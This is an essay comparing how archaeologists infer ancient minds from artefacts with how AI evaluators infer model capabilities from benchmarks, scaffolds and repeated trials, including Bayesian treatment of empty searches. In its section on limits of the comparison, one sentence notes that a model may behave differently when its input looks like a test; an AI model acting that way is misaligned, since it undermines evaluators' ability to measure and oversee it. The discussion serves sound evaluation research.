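# Inferring hidden cognitive capacities from limited traces, in archaeology and in AI evaluation

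## Capacities, behaviour and the traces that behaviour leaves

Cognitive archaeologists try to establish what extinct people could think and do, and AI evaluators try to establish what an AI model can do. Neither group can observe an ability directly. Archaeologists must infer it from objects that survived in the ground, and evaluators must infer it from a model's outputs in a limited set of tests.

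When researchers find no evidence of an ability, the ability may have been absent, or it may have left nothing to find. Suppose a team excavates a cave and finds several thousand stone tools but no beads, pendants or other ornaments. The people of the cave may have had no notion of personal ornament, or they may have worn feathers, which rotted. Similarly, suppose a laboratory gives a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) fifty tasks in computer security, and the model fails them all. The model may be unable to break into computers, or it may have hit a limit on the length of its answers just before it reached a solution.

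### What the two fields study

*An Introduction to Cognitive Archaeology*, a review article for psychologists, defines the field as the study of human cognitive evolution by applying cognitive science to prehistoric remains. Currie, Killin, Lequin and colleagues (2024), in *Past Materials, Past Minds*, prefer the name "cognitive paleoanthropology" because fossils are relevant evidence as well as artefacts. They study the hominins, the lineage from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to living people.

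The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago and made handaxes, symmetrical tools flaked on both faces, whose design lasted for nearly 2 million years. *Homo sapiens* skeletons, which have the basic modern form, date back to roughly 250,000–300,000 years ago. For most of the time since then, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with other hominins, including the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia and the Denisovans further east, and interbred with both.

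Many of the sharpest disputes concern small objects from the past 200,000 years. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, for example, archaeologists found 41 perforated sea-snail shells from about 75,000 years ago. The team interpreted the shells as beads, and the beads as evidence that their wearers had fully grammatical language. This is a minimal-capacity inference, an argument from an artefact to the least ability needed to produce it.

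An AI capability evaluation has five parts. The first two are the model and the prompt, which is the text that sets the task. The third is a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness and say that it builds prompts, processes answers, calls outside tools and runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The fourth is a token budget, which the evaluator sets to limit how much text the model may read and write during one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. The fifth is a scoring rule, which may rely on a match with a stored answer, a program that checks the result or a human grader.

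A score therefore describes the model in combination with the other four parts. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, more tools, more computation or extra training. Two laboratories that test the same model with different elicitation can honestly report different abilities.

### The chain from capacity to report

A capacity is what an agent or system could do under suitable conditions, whether or not it ever does it. Behaviour is what it actually does. A trace is any lasting result of behaviour that an investigator can examine, such as a stone tool or a recorded model output. A capacity shows up in a publication only if the agent or system uses it, the behaviour leaves a trace, the trace survives, and investigators find and report it.

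| Link | The cave | The security test |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The people could make and understand ornaments | The model could break into a computer under suitable conditions |
| Behaviour | They did make and wear some | The model uses that ability on the task |
| Trace | Ornaments ended up in the cave floor | The successful steps appear in the output |
| Surviving trace | The material outlasted the soil | The full output stays in a stored log |
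| Trace found and reported | Excavators recovered, recognised and published it | The scoring rule counted it and the evaluator published the result |

Each row of the table leads to the one below it, and investigators reason from the last row back to the first. This is difficult because a break at any step produces the same last row, an absence of ornaments or of successes. Archaeologists have long asked for a theory of the whole sequence. Perreault (2023), in *Archaeology after the loss of innocence*, returns to a 1973 article in which David Clarke called for a general theory connecting "predepositional, depositional, postdepositional, retrieval, analytical and interpretive models". Clarke's list is more detailed than the table but follows the same order, from what people did, through what happened in the ground, to how scholars recovered and interpreted the remains.

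The two fields lose evidence at different stages. In archaeology, a great deal is lost because traces do not survive. Currie and colleagues point out that the earliest known trace of an activity need not date its beginning, because earlier instances may be "archaeologically invisible". A computer can store every word that a model writes, so survival is seldom a problem in AI evaluation. Evidence is lost earlier, when the test conditions keep the model from using an ability, and later, when the evaluator reduces thousands of pages of output to one figure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises this last step in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Mitchell writes that nearly all studies of AI performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions)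 report only accuracy. They leave out whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether small changes to a question reduce its accuracy, and how it arrives at its answers.

### False negatives and false positives

An investigator who infers capacities from behaviour or its traces can make two kinds of error. A false negative is the conclusion that a capacity is absent when it is present. A false positive is the conclusion that a capacity is present when it is absent. If a cave's inhabitants could make ornaments, for example, the false negative is the conclusion that they could not, rather than the lack of ornaments in the cave.

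One set of experiments showed that counting correct answers can both overstate and understate a model's reasoning. Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other leading models of the time on ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked for the rule in words. When the models received the grids as arrays of numbers and answered correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. Otherwise, their rule was wrong, or it fitted the examples by relying on a feature that the designers had not meant to matter, such as the numbers standing for the colours. Counting only correct grids would have credited the models with more abstract reasoning than they had used. When the same models received the puzzles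 as pictures, they scored badly, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they misjudged the dimensions of the grid, so the same count would have credited them with too little in those cases.

Perreault traces both errors in archaeology to the loss of information. Archaeologists often accept an interpretation because it is consistent with the data, but such an incomplete record is consistent with many interpretations. Perreault wants them to wait for a "smoking gun", meaning any evidence that distinguishes one plausible hypothesis from its rivals, whether a single find or a dataset of thousands of points. Many questions about ancient individuals and their motives would then stay unanswered, perhaps permanently. Some archaeologists object that hard questions push the field to invent new methods, but Perreault replies that most new methods come from outside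 archaeology anyway. By this standard, neither the cave nor the security test provides conclusive evidence yet.

### Competence and performance

AI researchers now describe the gap between ability and behaviour in terms that linguists introduced in the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who never had memory lapses, got distracted or made slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to work out from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky notes that a child learning the language faces the same task. Archaeologists face a similar problem, but with much poorer data than linguists have.

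Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines by drawing on examples from infants and apes. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. To test this knowledge without relying on hand control, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which showed that they had knowledge of gravity that their poor hand control had hidden.

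Firestone's other example had the opposite result. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to talk, but this might be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught it American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, even with the vocal obstacle removed, which made it safer to conclude that the competence was missing. Without such tests, the distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure. A claim of hidden competence has to name the obstacle, and it becomes doubtful if the failure persists once the obstacle is removed.

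Chomsky's definition refers to knowledge, and some readers will object to ascribing knowledge to software. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence in this sense is close to capacity as defined above. They observe that psychologists use the distinction to explain both why a student who cheats can succeed without competence and why an anxious student can fail despite having it. Researchers studying language models almost always use it to explain away successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that a reasonable wish to avoid humanising the models has led researchers to take the models' failures at face value too readily. They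 point out that the same model can go from failing a task to succeeding at it simply because it is allowed to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

The hard part is agreeing on what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people at letter puzzles of the form "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then set the puzzles in a made-up alphabet with some letters out of order. People did about as well as before and the GPT models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's group answered that the new version required counting along the alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool for running code, and that counting is not analogy. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards this reply. It is a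 fair reply, but it depends on first deciding what analogical reasoning includes, which we cannot do from the scores.

### The nearest published comparison

No author seems to have compared archaeology and AI evaluation at any length. The closest published work borrows from the study of animals and infants. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends the methods of developmental psychology, arguing that young children are already a kind of alien intelligence whose concepts scientists have had to work out from the outside.

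Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, make the corresponding proposal for comparative cognition, the study of behaviour and thinking in non-human animals. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. If so, tests designed for people may overestimate or underestimate a computer's capacities, as they have done with animals for a century.

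Voudouris and colleagues use research on dogs as their example of a false negative. In one standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. The container itself turned out to be distracting them, and studies with several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to the trouble language models have had with adding large numbers. A model receives text in tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes long strings of digits awkward to add. When researchers reduced this problem, performance rose sharply.

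Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, is an example of a false positive. An official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to programs that recognise objects in photographs, because the programs' accuracy can collapse after changes to an image too slight for a person to see. Firestone is more cautious, arguing that people and machines take in images differently and choose from different sets of answers, so a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that their underlying abilities differ.

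A psychologist who doubts a result from an animal or infant can run another test, but an archaeologist has to reason about subjects who can no longer be tested and whose traces have mostly disappeared.

### Where the comparison is limited

In this respect evaluators are much closer to the psychologist. They can rerun a failed test with a clearer prompt, a better scaffold or ten times the token budget. Archaeologists can dig another site, but as Perreault says, they must find traces in the field and cannot manufacture them in a laboratory. Experiments help them less directly. Researchers studying the Blombos shells pierced modern shells with copies of the cave's bone tools and got similar holes. This showed how someone could have made the beads, but not what the beads meant to anyone.

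Evaluators can also look inside the system. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned a form of addition. The researchers could see that the network had built a general method for solving the problems while memorised answers were still lowering its test scores. Nobody can examine a Neanderthal brain this way, but archaeologists do have some indirect evidence. Piszczek, Kaczanowska and Haubensak (2023), in *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind*, point to casts of the inside of ancient skulls and to experiments that put archaic gene variants into organoids, small clumps of living tissue grown in the laboratory. These offer evidence about how brains developed, but they are a long way from showing whether a particular group made ornaments.

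Unlike archaeologists, evaluators can also train a model a little further and see whether an ability appears. If one does, it may be unclear whether the training uncovered the ability or created it.

Other differences favour the archaeologist. A buried tool does not react to excavation, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Extinct humans were also our relatives, who had hands, needed food and raised children, so archaeologists can check their ideas against living people and apes. Psychological experiments rest on many such background assumptions about how humans work, and Millière and Rathkopf see no prior reason to expect those assumptions to hold for language models.

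The two fields also differ in how much time they have to correct mistakes. *Homo erectus* will be the same species in fifty years, so a better excavation can still correct a mistaken claim about it then, but AI developers replace their models within months. Mitchell admires a dispute in psychology over whether infants prefer helpful puppets to unhelpful ones. A positive result in 2007 was challenged in 2012 and defended in 2015, and a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference. Infants changed little over those seventeen years, but no AI model stays in use that long. Mitchell reports that researchers who publish negative findings about models often hear that such results are not worth publishing because the technology is improving so fast.

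## Working back from an artefact to the least mind that could have made it

In *From Things to Thinking*, Currie and Killin use the term "trace-based reasoning" for arguments from surviving objects to past minds. The archaeologist starts from a trace that exists today and reaches a claim about the past through a midrange theory, an account of how past events could have produced the trace. One of their examples is a flute from Hohle Fels cave in Germany, carved from a vulture's wing bone about 40,000 years ago. It has five finger holes, and cut marks beside them suggest that the maker measured where to put them. The midrange theory here is mostly practical knowledge about flutes. Nobody invents such an instrument in one attempt, so its maker must have learned from an established musical tradition.

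In 1954 the archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked inferences from artefacts as rungs on a ladder. The lowest rung is inferring the technique that produced an object. The next rungs are inferring how people got their food, then their social and political institutions, and finally their religious life. Pain, Brown and Shipton place inferences about cognitive capacities above the top rung in *Introduction to thematic section*.

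### From a stone point to a bow

Coolidge, Haidle and colleagues (2016), in *Bridging theory and bow hunting*, show how many separate arguments it takes to infer advanced cognitive capacities from artefacts. Finds from southern Africa now date the bow to between 37,000 and 65,000 years ago, and perhaps as early as 71,000, whereas archaeologists long thought it was invented within the past 12,000 years or so. The finds are mostly small stone and bone tools, always associated with *Homo sapiens*. Coolidge and colleagues infer the makers' cognitive capacities from these tools through a series of bridging arguments, each of which has to justify one step.

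The first inference in the series is that the find was part of a weapon. A small sharp stone could have served many purposes. The case that these stones were arrow tips rests on records of southern African hunters who used such stones on their arrows, and on stone-tipped arrows from Later Stone Age sites, which show that the practice is older than the records. Nearly all specialists in the South African Stone Age accept this inference.

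The next step is to infer from the weapon the actions needed to make and use it. Lombard and Haidle worked these out in *Thinking a bow-and-arrow set* (2012), drawing on experiments, excavated finds and descriptions of recent hunters. They diagrammed what the maker had to perceive and do to solve each problem. The result was one large plan made up of fairly self-contained jobs, such as shaping the stave of the bow. The last step, inferring the cognitive systems behind these actions, is much harder.

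### Why counting steps does not measure a mind

According to Coolidge and colleagues, archaeologists often count the parts and steps in a procedure and treat the total as a measure of cognition, without justifying the step from behaviour to cognition. That step needs an explicit hypothesis about cognitive systems, because several different cognitive processes could produce the same behaviour. Coolidge and colleagues want archaeologists to prefer the simplest system that accounts for the find.

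Most of the work on a bow relies on expert cognition, the kind of thinking behind a practised musician's or chess player's skill. Through years of repetition, people group small actions into chunks and link the chunks into chains, so that finishing one chunk brings the next to mind. Experts also remember alternatives, such as the at least four ways to bend a bow stave, and local conditions can prompt the right one. A learner can lengthen a chain by practising more, so a fifty-step procedure may require a longer apprenticeship than a ten-step one without requiring a different kind of mind.

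Coolidge and colleagues trace elements of expert cognition back to the oldest known stone tools. They suspect that *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier large-brained hominin, could have learned most or all of the separate jobs in making a bow and arrow, but doubt that it could have organised them into a whole. The bow has to suit the arrow, and both have to suit the prey. The maker gathers materials for jobs that have not yet begun, stops work, and resumes it in another place. Someone who relied on each step to prompt the next could not work this way. Coolidge and colleagues propose that the maker needed a fully modern form of episodic memory, which lets people re-experience past events and recombine them to imagine future ones.

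On this account, the evidence for a more capable mind lies in the gaps between the steps, however many there are. It is still the weakest of the bridges. Coolidge and colleagues describe imagining oneself in the future as "the best means" of keeping the whole system in view, but it would have to be the only means to count as part of the least capacity required. Perhaps a group with fixed seasonal habits could have coordinated the work with less capacity. The paper does not test such an alternative, and its conclusion is suitably tentative.

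### When the technology changes

The bow argument is a minimal-capacity inference, which starts from a single technology. In *Evidence, Inference and Human Evolution*, Pain (2022) contrasts this with a cognitive-transition inference, which goes from a change in technology to a change in minds. The archaeologist works out the minimum cognitive capacities needed for an older technology and for a newer one, then identifies a capacity that best explains the newer technology but not the older. They conclude that people lacked this capacity when they made the older things and that it first appeared with the newer ones.

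Pain's main example, from Coolidge and Wynn, is a figurine about 40,000 years old from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany, which has a human body and a lion's head. They argue that its maker needed an enhanced working memory to hold two concepts in attention and combine them. They think the much older shell beads from Blombos Cave required less working memory, because people can learn by simple association that a bead marks a member of a group. They conclude that a change in the brain enhanced working memory, probably not much earlier than 40,000 years ago.

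The conclusion of this argument goes well beyond the two minimal-capacity inferences it contains. Even if the beads did not require enhanced working memory, their makers may have had it. The argument also works only if better minds caused the better technology, and Pain gives several reasons to doubt this. Very large-brained hominins had existed for at least 150,000 years before the burst of new objects in Europe that includes the figurine. At Nadaouiyeh Aïn Askar in Syria, the oldest handaxes are the most refined. Over the next 225,000 years, handaxes there became more irregular and their makers had more flaking accidents, which would be strange if the quality of tools depended only on intelligence.

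A shrinking population could be a rival explanation for the decline in Syria. Powell and colleagues modelled how skills pass from experts to novices, and found that a larger population can maintain more complex technology across generations. The environment is another possible explanation. Torrence found that hunter-gatherers at higher latitudes have more complex toolkits, probably because a failed hunt has worse consequences for them. Those were recent peoples with the same innate potential, so differences in brains cannot explain the pattern. Such differences may not explain the history of the bow either. Lombard and Parsons (2011), in *What happened to the human mind after the Howiesons Poort?*, argue that communities in southern Africa invented the bow and then possibly stopped using it, and all of them were *Homo sapiens*.

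Pain wants to keep transition inferences because minimal-capacity inferences alone cannot show when a capacity emerged. The rival explanations have problems too, since ancient population sizes are very hard to estimate. To sort out the causes, Pain borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kenneth Waters. A match needs both oxygen and a strike to light, but if the oxygen level was constant and only the striking changed, the strike made the actual difference. If the oxygen level changed as well, both made an actual difference. An archaeologist who wants to credit a change in minds has to show that minds changed at the right time, and then find out what else changed with them.

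### A lower bound that depends on a theory

Even the more modest inference faces what Killin and Pain call the problem of minimum necessary competence. Ancient people may have done their most sophisticated thinking in activities that left nothing in the ground. Their tools therefore set only a lower bound on what they could do, much as a shopping list shows that its author could write but not whether they could write a novel. Killin and Pain add that archaeologists with different theories of cognition will disagree even about where this lower bound lies.

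Researchers disagree about how much planning went into the Acheulean handaxe, a teardrop-shaped stone tool that *Homo erectus* and later hominins made. Tomlinson believes that its makers followed a standard sequence of gestures without planning the result, and that its symmetry was a by-product. Malafouris also denies that they planned their blows in advance, and locates the thinking in the interaction between body and stone. But Hiscock argues that a maker had to anticipate problems, choose among remedies and picture the outcome of future blows. The handaxe is therefore evidence of planning if Hiscock is right, but of little more than practised movement if Tomlinson is.

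Killin and Pain recommend combining independent lines of evidence, because a closer look at a single handaxe will not settle this. Shipton and colleagues asked whether symmetry could have arisen unintentionally. They had people copy drawings of handaxes, each working from the previous person's copy. Asymmetrical drawings became more symmetrical along the chain, but symmetrical ones became less so, which suggests that people do not impose symmetry automatically. Among real tools, symmetry did not depend on whether the makers had flaked both faces or on how much stone they had removed, and some makers achieved it while flaking only one face.

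Stout's group scanned the brains of expert toolmakers and found that making handaxes engaged frontal regions involved in planning, while simpler flaking did not. Data from a sensor glove showed that both tasks made equally complex demands on the hand holding the stone, so harder handling did not explain the difference in brain activity.

Killin and Pain conclude that the makers probably had at least a crude mental template and an intentional sensitivity to symmetry. The evidence counts against interpretations that credit the makers with the least cognition, but all the participants were modern humans, and a living expert may use a brain region for a task that *Homo erectus* did another way.

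Sceptics about this field usually complain that too little evidence has survived. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that history does not leave enough traces for anyone to know how cognition evolved. Currie and Killin disagree. They accept that some evidence is very thin (scientists know the Denisovans from only a few bone fragments), but museums hold vast numbers of tools, and every tool carries information about the person who made it. They think archaeologists more often lack a midrange theory good enough to extract that information. The handaxe dispute fits their view, because both sides have plenty of handaxes.

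Killin's two papers differ on which sort of theory is missing. With Currie, he argues that disputes like the one with Tomlinson seldom depend on grand theories of the mind, since one can investigate whether a task needs forward planning without settling how brains plan, but with Pain he treats the same dispute as one that background theory decides. Both views can be partly right. Practical knowledge of stone-working can establish that the maker had to correct mistakes as they arose, but it takes a theory of cognition to say whether correcting them requires a plan in the head. The choice of theory also affects how researchers interpret the bow. Walls (2019), in *The bow and arrow and early human sociality*, takes an enactive perspective, which treats thinking as part of practical activity, and so begins with communities using bows in their surroundings.

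### A passed task as a lower bound

When an AI model passes a task, evaluators also infer that the system had at least the capacities the task required. But the system includes the scaffold, or harness, around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

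To credit the model alone, an evaluator needs a further bridging argument about which part of the system did what. In the bow example, Coolidge and colleagues thought that many hominins could have learned the separate jobs, and took the coordination of those jobs as evidence of a more capable mind. Some scaffolds keep the plan in a file, return it to the model at each stage and run checks on the work. If the scaffold handles the coordination, a pass may show only that the model can do the separate jobs.

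*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models under several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the models themselves. It measures how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking models. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but it means that a ranking from one scaffold may not hold under another.

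Luck is also a problem because a minimal-capacity inference, as Pain notes, assumes that the maker could produce the tool again with some reliability. Archaeologists can usually assume this for handaxes because makers produced so many. One successful run doesn't establish it for a model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 in an unchanged rerun.

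Counting steps also misleads in AI evaluation, because a long and elaborate record of work may come from a system that is stuck. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the median successful run. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another, with little difference in accuracy.

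### A jump in scores between two releases

Suppose a developer's new model solves tasks that its predecessor failed, and commentators conclude that the new model has gained an ability. This is a cognitive-transition inference, and it has the same weaknesses here as in archaeology. The old model may have had the ability without showing it, and something other than the model may have changed between the two tests.

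The scaffold is the obvious rival explanation, much as environment and population are in archaeology. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites a benchmark related to the one above, on which changing the scaffold alone shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), finds that developers' reported scores are consistently higher than the best open-source results, and attributes a 2–4% advantage to scaffold choices. A launch announcement that compares a new model in a new scaffold with an old model in an old one could therefore report a gain of that size even if the model had not improved.

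Larger jumps are harder to explain away. The survey and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) give figures for cases where either the model or the scaffold stayed the same.

| Stayed the same | Changed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent scaffold with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% to 73.2% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent scaffold to Agentless | 23.2% to 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
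| One scaffold | Twelve models | Range of 16.8 points | *What Does a Harness Buy?* |
| One model | Five scaffolds | Range of 4.9 points | *What Does a Harness Buy?* |

The last two rows come mostly from single runs, so chance accounts for an unknown part of both ranges. Other evidence also suggests that the scaffold's effect on accuracy can be small. Across 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, differences between the tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the other two. A rise of 24 points within one scaffold is good evidence of a better model, but a rise of 3 points with a new scaffold is not.

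In Waters's terms, evaluators can find out which change made the difference by varying one thing at a time, running the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one. Archaeologists cannot do the same by giving the people of Blombos Cave the tools and teachers of Ice Age Germany and seeing whether they carve a lion-headed figure. Evaluators do need to run all the combinations, though, because they cannot measure a scaffold's benefit on one model and subtract it from another model's score. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models under both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

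The way a scaffold is connected to a test can also produce a false transition. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Someone who saw only the two scores might have thought they came from different generations of model.

### What a pass leaves open

Currie and Killin point out that archaeologists can often establish the "performance specs" of an ancient mind, the operations it could carry out, without knowing how the brain was organised to do so. A passed task gives evaluators the same sort of knowledge. It shows that the system can produce an acceptable answer to this problem, but not whether it did so by general reasoning, a narrow routine or recall of something similar. Sometimes the test supplies the answer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions, for example,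 an official scaffold for one benchmark that gave models worked examples overlapping with the test questions.

Passing a test also doesn't show how far the ability extends. Human expertise is narrow, and a chess master's memory for positions does not help with making bows. *SciWorkBench* found different leaders in different sciences: GPT-5.6 Sol in biology, Claude Opus 5 in chemistry and materials, and Qwen3.8-Max in physics, each in a particular scaffold. A high score in one field is weak evidence of ability in another, even when the tasks look alike to a person.

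The archaeologists' rule of preferring the simplest sufficient system is hard to apply to language models. For hominins, comparison with apes and living people gives some idea of which capacities are simple and which are demanding. A toolmaker is very unlikely to have memorised thousands of other people's finished solutions, but a language model could well have done so, and this may be a simpler explanation than planning. Evaluators have far more traces than archaeologists, but they lack a well-tested theory of which processes are simple for a language model.

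## How much finding nothing tells you

Archaeologists and AI evaluators also draw conclusions from traces they failed to find. Finding nothing can be evidence of absence, so the common objection that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. If an excavator sieves all the soil from a dry cave where shell keeps well and finds no shell beads, it becomes less likely that the people there wore them. How much less likely depends on the chance that the excavator would have found beads if people had worn them.

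### The probability of a capacity after an empty search

Suppose an investigator thinks, before looking, that a capacity is present with probability p (the prior probability). The detection probability, d, is the chance that the investigation would find at least one trace if the capacity were present. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody mistakes anything else for a trace.

The investigator can then find nothing in two ways. Either the capacity is present and the search misses it, which has probability p(1−d), or the capacity is absent, which has probability 1−p. The probability that the capacity is present after an empty search is the share of this total that comes from misses:

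p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)]

If 500 of 1,000 caves housed people capable of making ornaments, p is 0.5. When d is 0.9, excavators find ornaments in 450 of those 500 caves and nothing in the remaining 50. They also find nothing in the 500 caves whose inhabitants lacked the ability. The probability that a cave without finds had capable inhabitants is therefore 50 out of 550, or about 0.09. When d is only 0.1, excavators find nothing in 450 of the caves with capable inhabitants, and the probability is 450 out of 950, or about 0.47. Finding nothing is therefore much stronger evidence against capability after a thorough search than after a poor one.

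The philosopher Elliott Sober separates two questions that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" conflates: whether failing to find something is evidence at all, and how strong that evidence is. Sober measures strength by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses. If d is the probability that a search detects a capacity that is present, the search finds nothing with probability 1−d when the capacity is present and with certainty when it is absent. The ratio in favor of absence is therefore 1/(1−d), which is 10 when d is 0.9 and about 1.1 when d is 0.1. Sober's main example is the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. If such a fossil would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, failing to find one must count against a shared ancestor, but perhaps only slightly, since so few animals leave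 fossils.

Irurtzun (2025) makes the same point about ancient minds in *Negative priors and inferences from absence of evidence*. A carving is evidence for a capacity only if carvings are more probable with the capacity than without it. A lack of carvings is then more probable without the capacity, so archaeologists who treat carvings as evidence for the capacity have to treat their absence as at least some evidence against it.

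The possibility of mistaken finds only slightly weakens the evidence from an empty search. If investigators wrongly report a trace 5% of the time when the capacity is absent, an empty search with d at 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 instead of 10. Mistakes matter much more when investigators do report a trace. Without the risk of error, that find would be conclusive, but with it the likelihood ratio in favor of the capacity is only 18.

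People can easily overestimate d, the chance that a search detects a capacity that exists, because detection requires all four steps from capacity to report. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, d is only 0.41. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the capacity exists from 0.5 to 0.37.

### Repeated attempts and the rule of three

Evaluators can raise d by running a test many times. Suppose a model that has the capacity succeeds on each attempt with probability q, independently of the other attempts. All n attempts fail with probability (1−q)^n, so d = 1−(1−q)^n. If q is 0.01, a hundred attempts give a d of about 0.63, and a hundred failures lower a prior of 0.5 only to about 0.27. Three hundred attempts give a d of about 0.95, and three hundred failures lower the same prior to about 0.05.

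Surgeons face the same problem when a complication has never happened to any of their patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a formula usually called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. This limit is the probability q at which n cases in a row without the event would happen just 5% of the time. Setting (1−q)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1−q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1−q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

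After a hundred failures the limit is 3%. For the model in the earlier example, which failed all fifty security tasks, it is 6%, provided that the fifty are a random sample of the tasks that matter. A 6% success rate could be enough for someone who can run the model thousands of times. No number of failures can exclude every success rate above zero, so evaluators have to choose the smallest rate that would concern them and divide three by it to get the approximate number of attempts they need. To exclude a rate of one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 attempts.

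The rule of three doesn't give the probability that the true rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior for the rate. Statisticians sometimes choose a prior meant to express no opinion, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors of this kind can give conflicting results when no successes have been observed. After a hundred failures, for example, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1 in 102 under a prior that makes every success rate equally likely, but 1 in 202 under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. The article recommends basing the prior on whatever real information is available.

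It also warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 30 patients, while an established one kills 2% of patients. A hospital that used the upper limit of 10% as its estimate of the new operation's death rate would reject the new operation.

### When failures share a cause

The formula for repeated attempts fails if one condition can spoil every attempt. Acid soil dissolves shell, so archaeologists may learn little more from twenty empty caves in the same acid soil than from one. Similarly, a scaffold that cuts off long answers will do so on every attempt. Repeating the test would also not have raised the score of the scaffold that did so badly with a minimal adapter.

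Suppose there is a 30% chance that something about the scaffold blocks every success. Otherwise, a model with the capacity succeeds on 1% of attempts, as before. The table gives the probability after n failures that the model has the capacity, starting from a prior of 0.5.

| Failed attempts | d if attempts are independent | Probability of the capacity | d with a 30% chance of a shared block | Probability of the capacity |
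|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

If a shared block could make every attempt fail, d cannot exceed 0.70, and the probability that the model has the capacity never falls below 0.23, however many attempts fail. After a thousand failures, an evaluator who assumed the attempts were independent would be almost certain, without good reason, that the model lacked the capacity.

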